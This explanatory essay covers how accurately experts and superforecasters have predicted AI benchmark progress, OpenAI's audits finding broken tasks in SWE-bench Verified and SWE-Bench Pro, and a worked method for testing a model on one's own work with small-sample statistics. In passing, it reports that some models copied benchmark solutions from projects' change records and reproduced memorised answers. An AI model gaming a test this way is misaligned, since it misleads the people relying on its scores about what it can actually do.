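There is much more evidence on whether experts can predict AI progress. Expertise isn't the same as frequent use, so forecasting results show how much knowledge of a field helps people predict, but provide little evidence about the effect of hours spent with a tool.

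The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers to 38 questions with what happened. The table shows the results for four AI benchmarks.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
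|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional questions) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the experts by less. Their advantage can't have come from years of using chatbots, since hardly anyone had used one like ChatGPT in 2022. It also may not mean that they understood AI better, because experts expected more progress than superforecasters in green technology too, where progress was slow. For 2024, the median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median superforecaster 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may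 tend to expect a lot of it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when it advances quickly.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Educated members of the public did far worse, roughly level with the bottom 3% of tournament participants. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Someone who wants to know how good AI will be next year may do better by extending the trend in published results than by trusting their own impression or an expert's.

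Experts' forecasts were still too low in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert appeared to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

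A reader commented on the post that the 33% was 5 problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts were forecasting the score itself, so their forecast was still too low, but the score is only a rough estimate of the model's ability.

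The groups differed less in the next comparison. In spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two.

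Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI.

| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
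| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of them also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, which is very good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did, so they were overconfident there.

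Most participants probably use AI a great deal, but Epoch AI didn't compare heavy users with light ones. Participants were also enthusiasts, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. People who always expect fast progress will look like good judges in a year when progress is fast, even if they have no other insight. But participants with shorter timelines scored no better than the rest.

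### What OpenAI found in two programming tests

Even if experience is an unreliable guide, it can be a useful check on published benchmarks, which can be wrong in ways that someone using the tool for real work would notice.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model tries to repair each fault, and hidden tests check the repair. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for repairs to separate faults that the instructions had left out.

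These flaws make models look worse than they are, but models can also look better than they are because they may have seen the answers in training. The faults and their repairs had been public for years, and companies train models on public software. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the instructions, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

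Forecasters may have overestimated the 2025 score because of the flawed problems the audit found, not because they misjudged the models. Those problems make up about 16% of the set (82 of 500), so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%.

OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 of 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them, or 27.4% of the full set. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

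The best models had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least about one task in ten must have been both broken and passed. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

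*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. That range doesn't clearly conflict with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25% without the tasks whose main problem was a loose test.

### What a test on one's own work adds

Mollick advises people to test models on their own work. One advantage is that, if their files have never been public, an AI company can't train a model on the answers to their test, although it can still train the model to write better summaries in general.

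A person's own tasks also have the right mix for testing a tool. A benchmark score averages results over tasks that somebody else chose, while a user needs the average over the tasks they will give the tool. The two averages can rank models in opposite orders. In the calculus example from Vafa and colleagues, the model that could do more also made more mistakes on the work its user gave it.

Using the tool can also reveal failures that no benchmark measures. For example, a programmer might notice that a bug fix passes every test but makes the code impossible for colleagues to read, or a parent might notice that a chatbot's error-free bedtime story is too frightening for a four-year-old.

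Most personal testing is much worse than this, however. People try three or four tasks, often ones they are curious about or ones the last model failed. They decide what counts as success after seeing the answer. They also have no baseline, so they can misjudge how much time the tool saves as badly as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. A benchmark with flawed questions may still be better evidence than a few casual requests. People can fix these problems by borrowing some of the benchmark makers' methods.

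### How to run a small test

Suppose an editor at a local newspaper wants to know whether an AI model can summarise council minutes well enough to print after a light edit.

She first writes down the model's exact name, the date, her subscription plan, the reasoning setting and whether she is using a chat window or an agent. Without this record, she won't know later whether her result applies to a current model or an outdated one. She also saves her request and uses the same wording every time.

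Next she chooses the tasks before seeing any results. She draws 20 sets of minutes at random from last year's files, because if she picked them herself she might choose the most memorable meetings. She also decides that a summary passes only if it gets every decision and every sum of money right and invents nothing. If she then fails a summary for lacking a headline she never asked for, she repeats a mistake OpenAI found in its audits, where a test required `get_annotation` although the task had not asked for it.

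Before each run, the editor writes down how likely she thinks the summary is to pass. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* recommends doing this for AI progress in general, because the project's staff found it useful to record their forecasts for 2025 and compare them with what happened. A written forecast also stops the editor from deciding afterwards that she knew the result all along.

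She runs each task three times, each in a new chat, because the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. She then mixes the AI summaries with some written by the newspaper's own staff, removes all the names, and asks a colleague to score them against the minutes. If the colleague can't tell which summaries the AI wrote, their opinion of AI can't affect the scores. For GDPval, a test of professional work, OpenAI similarly uses tasks that experts write privately and has trained reviewers grade the results.

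To learn whether the tool saves time, she needs some summaries written without it. She takes another dozen sets of minutes and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to use AI. She times everything, including writing the request and correcting the result. A dozen tasks will reveal only a large difference, but timing them is better than guessing how long the work would have taken without AI.

When the company replaces the model, she repeats the test with the same minutes and the same rules for passing.

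### What 14 successes in 20 tasks show

On the first run, 14 of the 20 summaries pass, a success rate of 70%. The true rate, meaning the share the model would get right over a very large number of similar minutes, could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives a plausible range:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval is about 48% to 85%, so the editor can't tell whether the model fails half the time or about one time in seven.

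| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 280 of 400 | 65% to 74% |

To halve the width of the range, she needs roughly four times as many tasks. But even the wide range rules out the claims that the model nearly always gets council minutes right and that it hardly ever does.

The repeated runs don't count as extra tasks. Suppose every summary that passed the first time passes all three times, and every one that failed keeps failing. The editor now has 42 passes in 60 runs, and the formula would give 57% to 80%, but she has learned nothing more about how the model handles minutes it hasn't seen. She has learned that its failures depend on the document rather than on chance, so rerunning a failed summary won't help.

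Her predictions are a test of her own judgement. Suppose she gave 12 summaries a 90% chance of passing and the other 8 a 50% chance. She expected 14.8 passes in total and got 14, which looks excellent. But only 9 of the 12 she was sure about passed, along with 5 of the 8 she was unsure about. The Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, shows how well she did on individual summaries:

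Brier score = average of (prediction − outcome)²

An outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. Her score is 0.226, but it would have been 0.212 if she had given every summary her average prediction of 74%. She knew roughly how good the model was but not when to trust it, so she should check all the summaries, including the ones that look safe. With so few tasks, this too could be bad luck. Even someone whose 90% predictions are perfectly calibrated would see three or more failures in 12 about 11% of the time.

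Now suppose a new model passes 17 of the same 20. It succeeds on four summaries that the old model failed and fails on one that the old model got right. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would happen 37.5% of the time, so the editor has no good reason yet to think that the new model is better at this work. If it had passed all six that the old one failed and failed none that the old one passed, the figure would be about 3%, and she could be fairly confident that the new model was better.

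### Adding published results

The editor can combine her own result with a published one by deciding how many of her own tasks the published result is worth:

combined rate = (n × own rate + m × published rate) ÷ (n + m)

In this formula, n is the number of tasks she tested and m is how many of her own tasks she thinks the published result is worth. Suppose the model correctly summarised 85% of the documents in a benchmark of 500 business documents. If she counts that result as 10 of her own tasks, her estimate becomes 75%, and if she counts it as 40, her estimate becomes 80%. Counting it as 500 would give about 84%, and her own test would hardly matter, even though none of the 500 documents were council minutes.

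There is no formula for m. It should be larger when the published tasks resemble hers and the testers used the same model, settings and harness, and smaller when the tasks have been public for a long time or nobody has checked the scoring. After the audits, a programmer should give a SWE-Bench Pro score much less weight than 731 tasks would otherwise justify.

Published results are also better for some purposes. An organisation can test dozens of models on the same day, and the editor can use its results to choose the two or three worth her time. It can also test models from several years in the same way, which shows the pace of progress much better than her old notes do. Her two tests, with 14 and then 17 passes, are consistent with rapid improvement or none at all.

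Her test can't show what the model could do in a better harness, or whether it could do a reporter's whole job. It is almost useless for judging rare harms, because even 20 runs without a serious mistake would be consistent with such mistakes in up to 14% of uses, by the calculation behind the rule of three. It also provides no evidence about what a criminal might do with a different system.

Being good at short-term predictions doesn't settle the larger questions about risk either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate forecasters had been so far and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.
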